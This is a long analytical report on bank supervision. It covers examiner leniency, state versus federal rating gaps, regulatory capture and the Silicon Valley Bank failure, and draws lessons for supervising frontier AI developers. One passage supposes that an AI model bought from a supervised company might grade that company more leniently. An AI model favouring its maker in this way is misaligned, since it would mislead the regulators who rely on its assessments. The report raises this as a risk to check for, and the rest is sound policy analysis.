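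These effects are small. In every 100 examinations, working on-site would change about three more ratings by one grade. The on-site effect was concentrated in privately held companies, and it practically disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where a company had changed examiners. They suggest that too few companies switched between on-site and off-site work for this test to detect it. The effect of distance remained, so the evidence is stronger for having examiners nearby than for on-site visits.

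Tomy objects to the method because the difference between predicted and actual ratings contains everything the model leaves out, including random noise and any financial information the researchers omitted. This can bias the later comparisons, for instance because large companies are more likely to have traded shares. Tomy recommends estimating everything in a single step instead. The May 2026 version of the paper includes checks of this kind and finds similar results, but the checks cannot remove the noise.

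A bigger departure from the model is not necessarily a better one. An examiner who knows a bank's managers well might learn about a hidden weakness, or she might come to trust them too much. One has to look at what happened afterwards to tell the difference.

Beyhaghi and colleagues found that after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets fell by 5.9%, it lent less and its capital rose slightly. This shows that ratings matter to banks, but not that the examiners were right, because a poor rating brings restrictions either way. After a rating one grade more lenient than predicted, bad loans rose by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average level of 1.3%. Some of this leniency was probably a mistake, because bad loans should have fallen if lenient examiners had usually been acting on good news that the accounts missed.

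### Tough examiners and lenient years

The rating also depends on the examiner. Beyhaghi and colleagues measured each examiner's toughness from her ratings of other companies, then checked whether it predicted her rating of a given company. An examiner who was one grade tougher than the model on other companies was about a quarter of a grade tougher on this one. Few examiners differ by a full grade. With a more realistic difference of 0.4 grades, about one company in ten would get a worse rating just because it was assigned the tougher examiner.

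The researchers found no sign that this seemingly arbitrary difference came from the Federal Reserve deliberately sending its toughest examiners to the weakest companies. Tougher examiners did not start with companies that had worse ratings.

Examiners' average toughness also changed with the economy. During the 2008 crisis, ratings were 0.28 grades more lenient than the model predicted. By 2014, after Congress had passed stricter banking laws, they were 0.08 grades tougher. They were relatively lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. The researchers conclude that examiners relax in good times, when banks are building up risks, and tighten after a crisis, when the economy most needs credit.

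The figures for 2014 and the years before 2023 fit that account, but ratings were most lenient during the crisis, when one would expect examiners to be alarmed. Examiners may have been slow to react. Banks' accounts deteriorated quickly in 2008, so the model would have predicted worse ratings at once, while examiners might have needed another visit before downgrading a bank. The researchers checked that the effect of distance was stable over time, but that check does not test whether accounts were related to ratings in the same way in 2008 as in calmer years. The pattern is good evidence that a rating of 2 meant different things in different years, but weaker evidence about why its meaning changed.

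### Supervisors compared with investors

Investors also judge banks, and the government does not have to pay them. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that, overall, signals from the stock and bond markets predicted changes in the performance of large bank holding companies much better than supervisors' assessments did. But supervisors might do better when they had inspected the company recently, which fits the idea that inspections give them useful information that soon goes out of date.

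Beyhaghi and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that investors lack some of what supervisors know. Bad news from an examination predicted a bank's later stock returns, and ratings contained information that market prices did not immediately reflect. A regulator should watch share prices between visits, but it cannot use them for most banks. Only about 15% of the examinations in Beyhaghi and colleagues' main analysis were of publicly traded companies.

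### Whether the Management rating predicts failure

None of these results isolates the Management rating. Halden, with a composite of 2 and a Management rating of 3, would appear in Correia and colleagues' main analysis only as a bank with a 2. Correia and colleagues report that all the component ratings worsen as failure approaches, most often those for capital, asset quality and earnings. That is to be expected when loans go bad, and it doesn't show whether examiners had noticed poor management earlier. Tomy asked which components predict failure best.

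Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a presentation for practitioners at the same conference, asserts that weaknesses in governance and management often appear before financial stress. That is plausible, and Texas City is a good example from another industry, but the presentation cites no specific study to support the claim. Examiners seem to give Management a lot of weight in the composite rating, but they could be wrong to do so.

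A fair test of the Management rating would check whether adding it to a bank's accounts and five other component ratings improves forecasts of failure several years ahead. Without the other ratings, the Management rating could appear to predict failure just because it partly reflects the bank's performance.

The most useful study would compare financially healthy banks that have a Management rating of 2 with equally healthy banks that have a 3. Suppose that 0.5% of the first group and 1% of the second fail within five years. That doubling of risk would matter, but a researcher would need about 4,700 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. Correia and colleagues had around 10,000 banks in total, most of which would not belong in either group. A researcher would do better to test whether the Management rating predicts something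 more common than failure, such as the share of a bank's loans that later go bad.

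## Why ratings become lenient: inconsistency, inflation and capture

A Management rating can predict a bank's later losses only if different examiners mean much the same thing by a 2, and often they don't. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners within the Federal Reserve are tougher than others. State supervisors also tend to give the same bank better grades than federal supervisors do. At least part of that gap looks like rating inflation, which means grades that are better than the firm's condition warrants, or that improve without the firm improving. Some explanations for leniency, such as poor training and concern for local jobs, have more support than the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

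### State and federal grades for the same bank

Federal and state examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks on a schedule, which Correia and colleagues used to study the 2008 crisis. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) had already used this schedule to compare federal and state grades in examinations from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, the grades should be the same on average if both agencies apply the same standard.

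Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades, so the average rating zigzagged. Among 100 banks, a first federal examination would produce about seven more downgrades than upgrades, and the state examination after it would produce about five more upgrades than downgrades. Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened the composite rating by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's rating over time.

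The gap appeared in all six CAMELS components and was widest for Management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to grade AI developers similarly, because grading their risk management would depend on the same kind of judgement.

The true gap may be even wider. Banks' costs, profits and bad loans had already begun to change in the two quarters before a federal examination, which suggests that some banks adjusted their books before the stricter examiner arrived. The comparison also covers only banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 at their last examination, because weaker banks are not part of the rotation.

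### Which examiner is right

If the FDIC gives Halden a 3 for Management and a state examiner gives it a 2, the FDIC may be too strict or the state too lenient. A constant difference would do little harm, because anyone who knew about it could adjust the state's grades. Leniency does more damage when it varies from bank to bank or year to year, because a 2 then has no fixed meaning.

To answer this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. In states where the gap was larger, more banks failed, banks repaid less of the capital the government gave them in the 2008 crisis, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at bigger discounts. An individual bank was also about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had been tougher on it than state examiners by one standard deviation more than usual.

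These results suggest that the states were too lenient, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, a problem bank is one with a composite rating of 4 or 5, so tough federal examiners could produce both the gap and the problem banks it appears to predict. The researchers controlled for each bank's average past rating, which reduces but does not remove this difficulty. Second, a local slump could both cause banks to fail and make state examiners reluctant to downgrade them, so leniency would be correlated with failure even if it did no harm.

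Correia and colleagues found that leniency made bank failures in the 2008 crisis later and costlier. This is better evidence, because the examination schedule determined which banks were treated strictly. Together, the two studies are good evidence that state examiners were too lenient in bad times. But the federal grades could also have been wrong, and perhaps too lenient.

### Banks that change regulator

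American banks can also choose who rates them by choosing their charter. The OCC supervises banks with a national charter, while a state agency and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervise those with a state charter. Rezende (2014) asked whether banks get better ratings by switching charters, in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*.

Rezende concluded that switching agencies improves a bank's rating by a large amount, whichever direction the bank switches. He suggests that agencies compete for banks by grading newcomers more leniently than similar banks they already supervise. Simply comparing ratings before and after a switch would be misleading, since banks that expect trouble may be more likely to switch. Rezende therefore used the fees that agencies charge, because a lower fee elsewhere might lead a bank to switch even if its condition hasn't changed.

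The raw figures show the opposite pattern. Among state-chartered banks with a rating of 1, Rezende reports that 82% of those that kept their charter received another 1, compared with 42% of those that moved to a national charter. For national banks, the shares were 85% and 80%. His conclusion therefore rests on the fee-based estimate, which is reasonable if weaker banks switch more often but would mislead if fees affected ratings in some other way, such as by paying for better examiners.

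Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating, so a rating of 2 understated risk more at a bank that had switched. This finding is more useful than the first for judging whether the ratings were right. Some of these banks may, however, have taken up riskier business after the examination, which examiners could not have graded. Banks also have legitimate reasons to switch, since Rosen (2005) found that switching raised their returns with little significant change in their risk.

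### Local jobs and poor training

Agarwal and colleagues tested three reasons why state examiners might be lenient and found that the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, the gap between federal and state grades widened by around 50%. Slower growth in house prices widened it too, by about 20%. A downgrade can lead a bank to close or merge with a bank from another state, and either can leave local people with fewer jobs and loans. State officials have an understandable reason to avoid this, but that reason makes them most lenient when weak banks most need attention.

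State agencies were also less lenient if they spent more of their budget on training or had more examiners with over five years' experience. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the agency's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a detectable difference. An agency that wants less lenient ratings should probably train the examiners it has before it hires more.

Federal agencies have a similar problem at the largest banks. Tarullo calculates that the combined assets of the five largest banking groups grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022. Those groups also trade complicated financial contracts on a far larger scale than before, and an examiner who learned the job by reading loan files at a small bank may not notice when one of these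 contracts is dangerous. She will then rate the bank too highly, even if she isn't trying to please anyone.

The researchers found no support for the third reason, corruption. States with more convictions of corrupt officials, or with weaker laws on integrity in government, did not have more lenient bank examiners. But these measures are crude, because a state's record on bribery is weak evidence of whether a particular bank influences a particular examiner. An earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), reported that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. At most, the later results suggest that corruption was not a large enough cause to show up in statewide data.

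### Jobs at the banks

Regulatory capture means that officials serve the interests of the firms they oversee, because of material incentives or a shared outlook. The best-known material incentive is the "revolving door", the movement of staff between agencies and banks. An examiner might give a bank a generous grade in the hope that it will later offer them a well-paid job in return.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested whether banks reward lenient officials with jobs by tracking when people moved between regulators and banks. They found that more people both joined and left regulators when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, more officials should leave for banks when enforcement is weak. Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks hire officials for their expertise, which is worth most when the rules are strict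 and complicated. They call this "regulatory schooling".

That is good evidence against a widespread trade in favours, but it cannot rule out favours between particular people, because it compares flows of workers with enforcement across whole states. Cochrane (2014) welcomed the study but called it a first step and noted how cautious the researchers were about their results. Schooling could also create a bad incentive, since officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules gain when the rules are hard to understand.

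*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* looked at the same question from the banks' side, using executives whom financial firms hired between 2001 and 2015. It reports that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day the firm announced that it had hired a former regulator. Investors evidently valued these hires, but they would have done so whether the new executives brought expertise or favours, so the share prices cannot show which they brought.

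Agarwal and colleagues also collected the career histories of former state examiners from a networking website and found that states whose examiners more often moved into finance were less lenient. They interpret these moves as a sign that the examiners were capable. But the frequency of moves also reflects how tempted examiners are to please future employers, so the result shows only that any harm from temptation was smaller than the benefit of talent. Tarullo accepts that some examiners probably are lenient toward a future employer, but he doubts that this explains much, because a bank has good reason to hire the most rigorous people it can find.

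### Shared outlook

An examiner might also become lenient without wanting anything from the bank. If she spends every day with its managers, she may come to see problems as they do and stop asking awkward questions.

David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found signs of capture in 2009, when he reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at the request of its president. Staff told him that colleagues deferred too much to the banks, and one said they saw capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. Staff also said that people were afraid to contradict their bosses. Tarullo notes that the New York Fed never formally adopted the review, which became public with the papers of the commission that investigated the financial crisis.

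Beim's interviews are valuable because deference rarely shows up in data. But he spoke to people who knew that the banks had just come close to collapse, and he had no comparable group of supervisors who had done well. He also didn't measure whether deferential examiners gave better grades. A researcher could test this by checking whether an examiner's grades for a bank improve the longer she stays with it, relative to a newcomer's grades.

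Examiners' fear of their bosses may matter as much as their sympathy for bankers. A new examiner with a fresh outlook will not help much if her manager dislikes bad news.

### Delay in closing failing lenders

Forbearance is a supervisor's delay in acting on a problem it already knows about. The standard example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when supervisors let many insolvent mortgage lenders stay open while their losses grew. The economist Edward Kane argued that officials kept lenders open because closing them would make the officials look like failures, and they wanted to leave for better-paid jobs first.

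Suppose an official supervises a hypothetical lender that would cost the deposit insurer $100 million if she closed it today. If she waits two years, the lender has a 30% chance of recovering at no cost and a 70% chance of failing at a cost of $180 million, so waiting costs the insurer $126 million on average. But she plans to leave in 18 months, so waiting would keep the failure off her record and leave any later failure on her successor's.

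Tarullo thinks this account is incomplete. Kane himself recognised that Congress pressed supervisors to keep lenders open, and that supervisors may have understood the danger only when many lenders were already in serious trouble. The theory also fits agency heads, who know roughly when they will leave, better than it fits ordinary examiners. Many examiners never wanted a banking career and could not have overruled their bosses anyway.

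It also does little to explain leniency towards a bank that still looks healthy, because the official has no failure to postpone. Since 1991, an agency's inspector general has had to investigate any bank failure that causes a material loss to the insurance fund. Examiners who worry about their reputation should therefore be stricter with healthy banks, in case one fails later and an investigator reads the file.

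Tarullo adds that supervisors do not seem to have delayed closures in the 2008 crisis as they did in the 1980s. Correia and colleagues' results suggest some delay, since lenient supervision kept failing banks open for more than a year longer. Both views can be right if the delay was much shorter than in the 1980s, or if lenient examiners had not yet made banks admit their losses. In the second case, supervisors failed to find the problem rather than finding it and delaying closure.

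### Why leniency goes unnoticed

Tarullo's own explanation starts with who finds out about a supervisor's mistakes. If an examiner is too harsh with Halden, its executives know at once and can complain to her superiors or to a member of Congress. If she is too lenient, probably nobody outside the bank will know. Outsiders can't see a flawed risk model the way neighbours can often see or smell a factory's pollution, and the flaw may do no damage until a recession years later. Supervisors therefore hear far more about being too strict than about being too lenient, even if they make both mistakes equally often.

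Few voters want strict bank supervision while the economy is doing well. In most areas of regulation, opposing groups, such as employers and workers, put pressure on officials. In banking, nearly everyone wants more credit until a crisis comes, and then blames the supervisors for allowing it. Tarullo compares this to interest rates, which the public generally likes low until prices rise quickly.

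In January 2006, the federal agencies proposed guidance to restrain banks that were lending heavily on commercial property. Banks and many members of Congress objected. At a hearing that September, members of both parties complained that the agencies would damage economic growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many of them after large losses on commercial property. A senior OCC examiner later said that it is hard to "tell people to stop lending" in a boom.

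The episode is strong evidence that supervisors faced pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed what they did. The agencies still issued final guidance in December 2006. Nobody can say how many examiners enforced it less firmly because of the hearing, which illustrates Tarullo's point about hidden leniency. Correia and colleagues found that tighter supervision does prevent some sound loans, so the members of Congress were partly right.

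An agency's leaders can use this secrecy to relax supervision without publishing a proposal and taking comments, as they must to relax a capital rule. They can tell examiners to concentrate on other things, or demand so much proof that formal action becomes rare. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". Leaders can also change what a grade means, which can improve a bank's rating without any examiner becoming more lenient.

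### How priorities turn into checklists

Leaders who want strict supervision can weaken it by accident. They see reports from many banks, so they may notice a danger that a single team of examiners would miss, and they sensibly tell every team to look for it. They do the same with each new danger, and after a few years the examiners have a long list of priorities and little time for anything else.

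An examiner who works through the list can defend herself if her bank fails. She can show that she checked the item that caused the failure or, if it was not on the list, say that she followed instructions. But if she neglects an item to pursue her own concern, she may annoy her superiors, and they may reject her conclusion. The bank may then learn that her agency does not support her and start to ignore her.

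Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they fear blame for missing something. They generally replied that their bank would probably not fail, but that they would suffer quickly for departing from their leaders' priorities. He admits this survey was unscientific, but the answers fit what staff told Beim about their bosses. They also explain leniency towards healthy banks, which Kane's theory does not.

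The same list can make supervision too strict on small matters. To show that she has covered an item, the examiner may write up a trivial fault or insist that Halden copy another bank's procedure when its own works equally well. A supervisor who only follows a list adds little to the rules, and can leave bankers complaining about needless demands while missing the risk that will make the bank fail.

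### Remedies

Alternating between federal and state examiners is a form of rotation, and its results are discouraging. Before alternation began, federal and state supervisors both took part in every examination of these banks. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar national banks and savings institutions over the two years before and after the change. Under alternation, ratings improved, while banks held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. The researchers interpret this as weaker supervision, because the stricter examiner now came only half as often. Moving individual examiners between banks might still make them less likely to adopt a bank's outlook, but each new examiner would need time to learn how the bank works.

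**Cooling-off periods.** For one year after leaving her agency, a senior examiner is barred by American law from joining a bank she recently examined. A short ban like this has few drawbacks and prevents the most obvious conflicts. A long ban on working anywhere in the industry would be riskier. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators already struggle to keep staff, especially educated ones, and Seru told PBS that completely closing the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that depend on a supply of skilled people. If skill reduces leniency, as the state data suggest, a ban that drives able people away could make grades more lenient.

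After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up committees to oversee the supervision of the eight largest American banking groups. Supervisors from different teams compare their banks, with input from economists and market specialists. An examiner can raise a tentative worry there without risking her reputation. Tarullo thinks this helps, though its effect is hard to measure and some participants told him that the process had become rigid. He sees no realistic way to extend it to thousands of other banks, because too few people have the necessary skills.

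A second rater is most useful if she grades the firm before she sees the first grade. If two examiners each miss a serious weakness 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they trained together and rely on the same company documents, both could miss it close to 30% of the time.

Publishing grades would let outsiders compare them with later results, and it might shame a lenient agency. But Tarullo points out that publication cannot reveal a problem the supervisor failed to see, and that supervisors might respond by moving their criticisms into private conversations. A bad grade also has larger consequences for a firm when it is published, so the firm has more reason to fight it. An agency could publish grades after five years, when they would still be useful to researchers but a bad grade would do the firm less harm.

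State agencies charge banks fees that rise with their assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. State leniency was about 30% greater for banks that were one standard deviation larger, which would make sense if agencies feared losing the banks that pay them most. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, and Agarwal and colleagues could not separate these explanations. An agency has a reason to please a bank that can take its fees to another regulator. A compulsory levy avoids this problem if the firm owes it regardless of who supervises it.

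**Independent budgets.** The three federal agencies fund themselves outside Congress's annual budget, which gives angry legislators less control over them. This does not protect them from the president. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. He fears that agency heads whom the president can dismiss at will are going to favor short-term growth over long-term safety.

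Some scholars propose paying examiners bonuses based on the market price of the shares and bonds of the bank they examine. Tarullo objects that prices cannot reflect a weakness investors do not know about, and that a bank may fail years after the responsible examiner has moved on. It would also be hard to decide whose bonus to cut when some members of a team saw the danger and others overruled them.

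**Written records of decisions.** After the 2023 bank failures, the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) proposed that agencies improve how they escalate concerns. Tarullo describes a process with named reviewers and deadlines, so that an investigator could later see who had dismissed a warning. This costs little, and apart from publication it is the only remedy that directly makes leniency more visible.

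Tarullo would have an AI model search each bank's data for warning signs. Unlike a human supervisor, the model would have no career to protect, and supervisors would have to record how they dealt with each warning. If a regulator of AI companies copied this idea, it might have to buy the model from a company it supervises, so it would need to check whether the model was more lenient toward that company.

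### Which pressures would be stronger in AI

A bank examiner can leave for any of thousands of banks, most of which she has never examined. An AI examiner who wants to keep working on the most capable models may have only five to ten possible employers, and her agency would supervise them all. She would still have some choice if she were barred only from joining the developer she examined, but if she were barred from every frontier developer she would have to give up her field, and many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms.

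The difference in pay could also be much larger. Suppose Marlow pays its safety engineers $1 million a year and the government pays an examiner $250,000. If pleasing Marlow raised the examiner's chance of a job there by ten percentage points, that would be worth $75,000 to her for each year she expected to stay, or 30% of her government salary. If Marlow hires for expertise, as banks seem to, the same pay gap gives her a reason to become very good at finding Marlow's mistakes. A regulator could encourage this by letting examiners publish technical work, so that employers can judge their skill from it.

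Scarce expertise is probably the more serious problem. Bank examiners have decades of loan losses to learn from, but an AI examiner often has to ask the developer what a test result means. If Marlow's engineers tell her that two days of testing was enough, she needs to know a lot about biology and language models to disagree. The experience of state bank agencies suggests that an office as small as New York's should fund training early.

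State regulators may also be reluctant to hurt a large local employer. California and New York benefit from developers' jobs and taxes, much as states benefit from their banks, and delaying a product launch would look especially costly in a slump. A bank can escape a fee by choosing another state's supervisor, but a developer could escape New York's levy only if it stopped operating frontier models in New York. It could still threaten to expand elsewhere. A federal supervisor would be less exposed to that threat, though developers might similarly threaten to expand in other countries.

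The small number of developers also makes some remedies easier. Tarullo objects that banking has too many firms for second raters, but giving each of ten developers a second team of five would take only 50 people. At the $250,000 each assumed earlier, they would cost $12.5 million a year. Publishing a bad grade would also be less dangerous than in banking, because a developer has no depositors who might all withdraw their money at once.

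Leniency would be harder to notice in AI than in banking, because investigators would have fewer failures to study. An AI regulator could find its mistakes sooner by having a second team grade a few developers each year without seeing the first team's grades. When an incident or a later test exposed a weakness, the regulator could record which team's grade had been more accurate.

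## Whether supervision of management prevented banking crises

In May 2022, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank that its board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate. They were right, but the bank still collapsed in March 2023 and set off a brief banking crisis. Studies that compare closely and loosely supervised banks do suggest that supervision makes individual banks safer, but none shows that it prevents system-wide crises.

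### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. These clients deposited enormous sums in 2020 and 2021, and the bank used much of the money to buy long-term government and mortgage bonds. The bonds were very unlikely to default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose. Clients could also withdraw their deposits quickly. By the end of 2022, 94% of deposits were above the federal insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Tarullo puts the share for the whole industry at about 45%.

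The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank jointly with a California agency. After the failure, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and released its ratings and confidential letters, which it rarely does, so the sequence of events is unusually clear.

| Date | Silicon Valley Bank | Its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Has about $50 billion in assets | Rate it 1 for liquidity and 2 for everything else |
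| March 2019, April 2020 | Keeps growing | Criticise its risk management but leave every rating unchanged |
| 2020–2021 | Passes $100 billion, then $200 billion | Confirm the same ratings in May 2021, then hand over to a larger team |
| November 2021 | | Issue six findings on liquidity and postpone a downgrade |
| March–July 2022 | Removes its protection against rising interest rates; its chief risk officer leaves in April | Issue three urgent findings on management on 31 May |
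| 17 August 2022 | | Cut Management and the composite to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
| October–November 2022 | Relaxes the assumptions in its liquidity stress test | Call its interest-rate model unreliable; plan to cut market risk from 2 to 3 |
| 8 March 2023 | Announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital | Are still drafting an informal agreement with the bank |
| 9 March 2023 | Loses $42 billion in deposits, a quarter of the total | |
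| 10 March 2023 | Faces requests for another $100 billion | California closes the bank |

Depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days in 2008. The FDIC later estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

The bank held a composite rating of 2 for the first five months of its last year. Management was the first component downgraded to 3, while capital, asset quality and earnings were still at 2. This somewhat supports the idea that examiners can see bad management before bad results. But the downgrade came only seven months before the failure, and supervisors had been raising problems with the bank's risk management since 2018.

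### What supervisors missed

Rising interest rates did more than anything else to ruin Silicon Valley Bank, and supervisors never examined its interest-rate risk thoroughly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) reports that before 2021, a single examiner covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity too, in two or three weeks. The larger team that followed discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first.

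During 2022, the unrealised loss on the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, nearly as much as its entire capital of $15.5 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its capital unless it sold the bonds, so it still appeared to have far more capital than the law required. According to Tarullo, the inspector general found that supervisors were reassured by the bonds' creditworthiness and did not see that higher interest rates would reduce the cash the bank could raise by selling them.

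Supervisors also misjudged the depositors. A common measure of stable funding excludes large fixed-term deposits and money placed through brokers. Silicon Valley Bank had little of either, so it scored well even though its money came from large accounts in one industry. Many of these customers knew one another and followed the same investors' advice. The inspector general thought that supervisors, like the bank's managers, had presumed that loyalty would keep the customers at the bank.

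The Federal Reserve OIG found that supervisors of large banks tend to concentrate on risk management and its processes. In November 2021, for instance, supervisors criticised the bank's stress test, liquidity risk limits and emergency funding plan. Yet in August 2022 they told the bank that its actual liquidity was sufficient. In January 2023, two months before the run, officials noted that the liquidity rating could go up or down depending on deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

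Bankers used this to argue that examiners should spend less time on management. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, likened the examiners' work to management consulting in 2023 testimony to the House Oversight Committee and said they should concentrate on core financial risks. His group's members would benefit from less scrutiny of their management, but he was right that the examiners paid too little attention to the bank's bonds and deposits.

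But the findings about process should have led supervisors to the financial problem. A stress test estimates how much cash a bank would need in a crisis, so once examiners had decided that the test was unreliable, they no longer had a good reason to believe that the bank had enough. The Federal Reserve's review makes the same point and says a much worse liquidity rating would have been justified. An AI supervisor could make a similar mistake with Marlow if she found that its safety tests were badly designed but still treated a clean test result as evidence that the model was safe.

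### What supervisors saw and did not act on

The bank had broken its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed this in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised it only in remarks and written advice that did not require a response. In May 2021, they left the Management rating at 2 because profits were strong and the weak controls had not yet caused a loss. This was a serious error, because supervisors grade controls so that they can act before a loss occurs.

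The bank twice responded to a bad result by changing the model. In April 2022, it assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without removing any of it. At the end of August, its own liquidity stress test showed a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October, it relaxed two assumptions in the test, which reduced its estimated cash needs by about $13 billion. Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a clearer warning sign. Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to assess them the following year.

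The shortfall also appeared to breach a federal rule that had applied to the bank since July 2022. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of it as "operational", meaning that the bank owned enough bonds but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly. In March 2023, it could not do so. It had not tested whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility.

The bank had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. Supervisors considered citing it for a violation, but did not because it was looking for a replacement. They had concluded that the previous officer lacked the experience for a large bank, and their pressure was part of the reason for the departure, which makes the vacancy weaker evidence of neglect. The bank had also bought most of its bonds while the post was filled.

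The Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2022) gave the bank until 31 August to deal with the three urgent findings on management. The bank hired new risk officers and listed the gaps in its controls, but it still held the same bonds and relied on the same depositors. According to the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action to make the bank hold less risk while it repaired its controls. Instead they spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement that the bank never received. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

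### Why they were slow

The new team wanted to downgrade the bank in late 2021, but the previous team had rated it satisfactory only a few months earlier. Officials delayed the rating until August 2022 to gather more evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* attributes the delay to a process that relied too much on consensus and on gathering more proof. The San Francisco Fed could issue ratings itself, but in practice it first sought agreement from officials in Washington.

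The review also blames a change of policy. Staff said that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to have more proof before criticising them. No written policy required this, and staff who had just missed a bank failure had an obvious reason to blame their leaders. But the staff gave one concrete example. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an informal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general's report, which it considers more independent than the Federal Reserve's, did not blame a less assertive culture.

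The shortage of staff is easier to verify. Supervisors' scheduled hours on the bank fell by over 40% from 2017 to 2020, while its assets doubled. About eight people supervised it before 2021. The Federal Reserve had also raised the asset threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed the move to a larger team by at least three years.

Federal Reserve staff in Washington, who grade each regional Reserve Bank's supervision every year, were supposed to catch mistakes like these. In 2022 they graded San Francisco's programme for large banks "Strong" and praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. A regulator that grades its own supervisors can therefore be wrong about them too, especially when the graders also took part in the decisions, as they did here.

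Stricter rules might have helped even if the supervisors had been no better. Under the liquidity requirements in force before 2019, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, so it would have had to act differently. The Federal Reserve concedes that one failure cannot show how much the managers, the rules, the supervisors or bad luck were to blame.

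### Signature and First Republic

Signature Bank and First Republic, both supervised by the FDIC, also failed that spring. Signature closed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. It too had grown fast, relied on uninsured deposits and served many customers in a single industry, in its case cryptocurrency. JD Supra reports that the FDIC's review faulted Signature's board and managers for pursuing rapid growth. The official reports found that the two banks' supervisors had also been slow to act on problems they had identified.

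First Republic, which failed on 1 May, had a smaller share of uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates than Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, though both measures were above average. Its customers withdrew their money after seeing what had happened at those two banks. Tarullo thinks First Republic might have survived if the other two had not failed. If so, better supervision of those two would have saved First Republic as well.

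### Supervision before the 2008 crisis

The ratings that most large banks held before 2008 are still confidential, so outsiders know about only a few cases. The most important is Washington Mutual, whose failure in September 2008 was the largest of any bank in American history. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC reported in 2010 that its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had kept its composite rating at 2 until early 2008. This resembles the case of Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody can tell from two failures how common such ratings were among large banks that survived.

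Bank survival is a poor measure of supervision in that period. The Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks in 2008 and 2009, and Tarullo thinks several very large ones might have failed without it. A study that counted only closures would classify those banks as successes.

Tarullo reports a fair degree of consensus that inadequate and outdated rules were the main government failure behind the crisis, and that supervision played a smaller part. In its 2011 report, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put more emphasis on officials who had ample powers and chose not to use them. These views overlap, because one of the commission's main examples was the Federal Reserve's failure to set standards for mortgage lending. Officials there had the power to set those standards, and their failure to do so left the rules inadequate.

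### A district that lost its supervisors

Researchers can test whether supervision works by comparing similar banks that received different amounts of it. An office move in 1983 provided an almost ideal comparison. The agency that oversaw savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. Those two had to cover almost 500 thrifts, or about 250 each, whereas three per supervisor was considered the normal maximum later in the savings and loan crisis.

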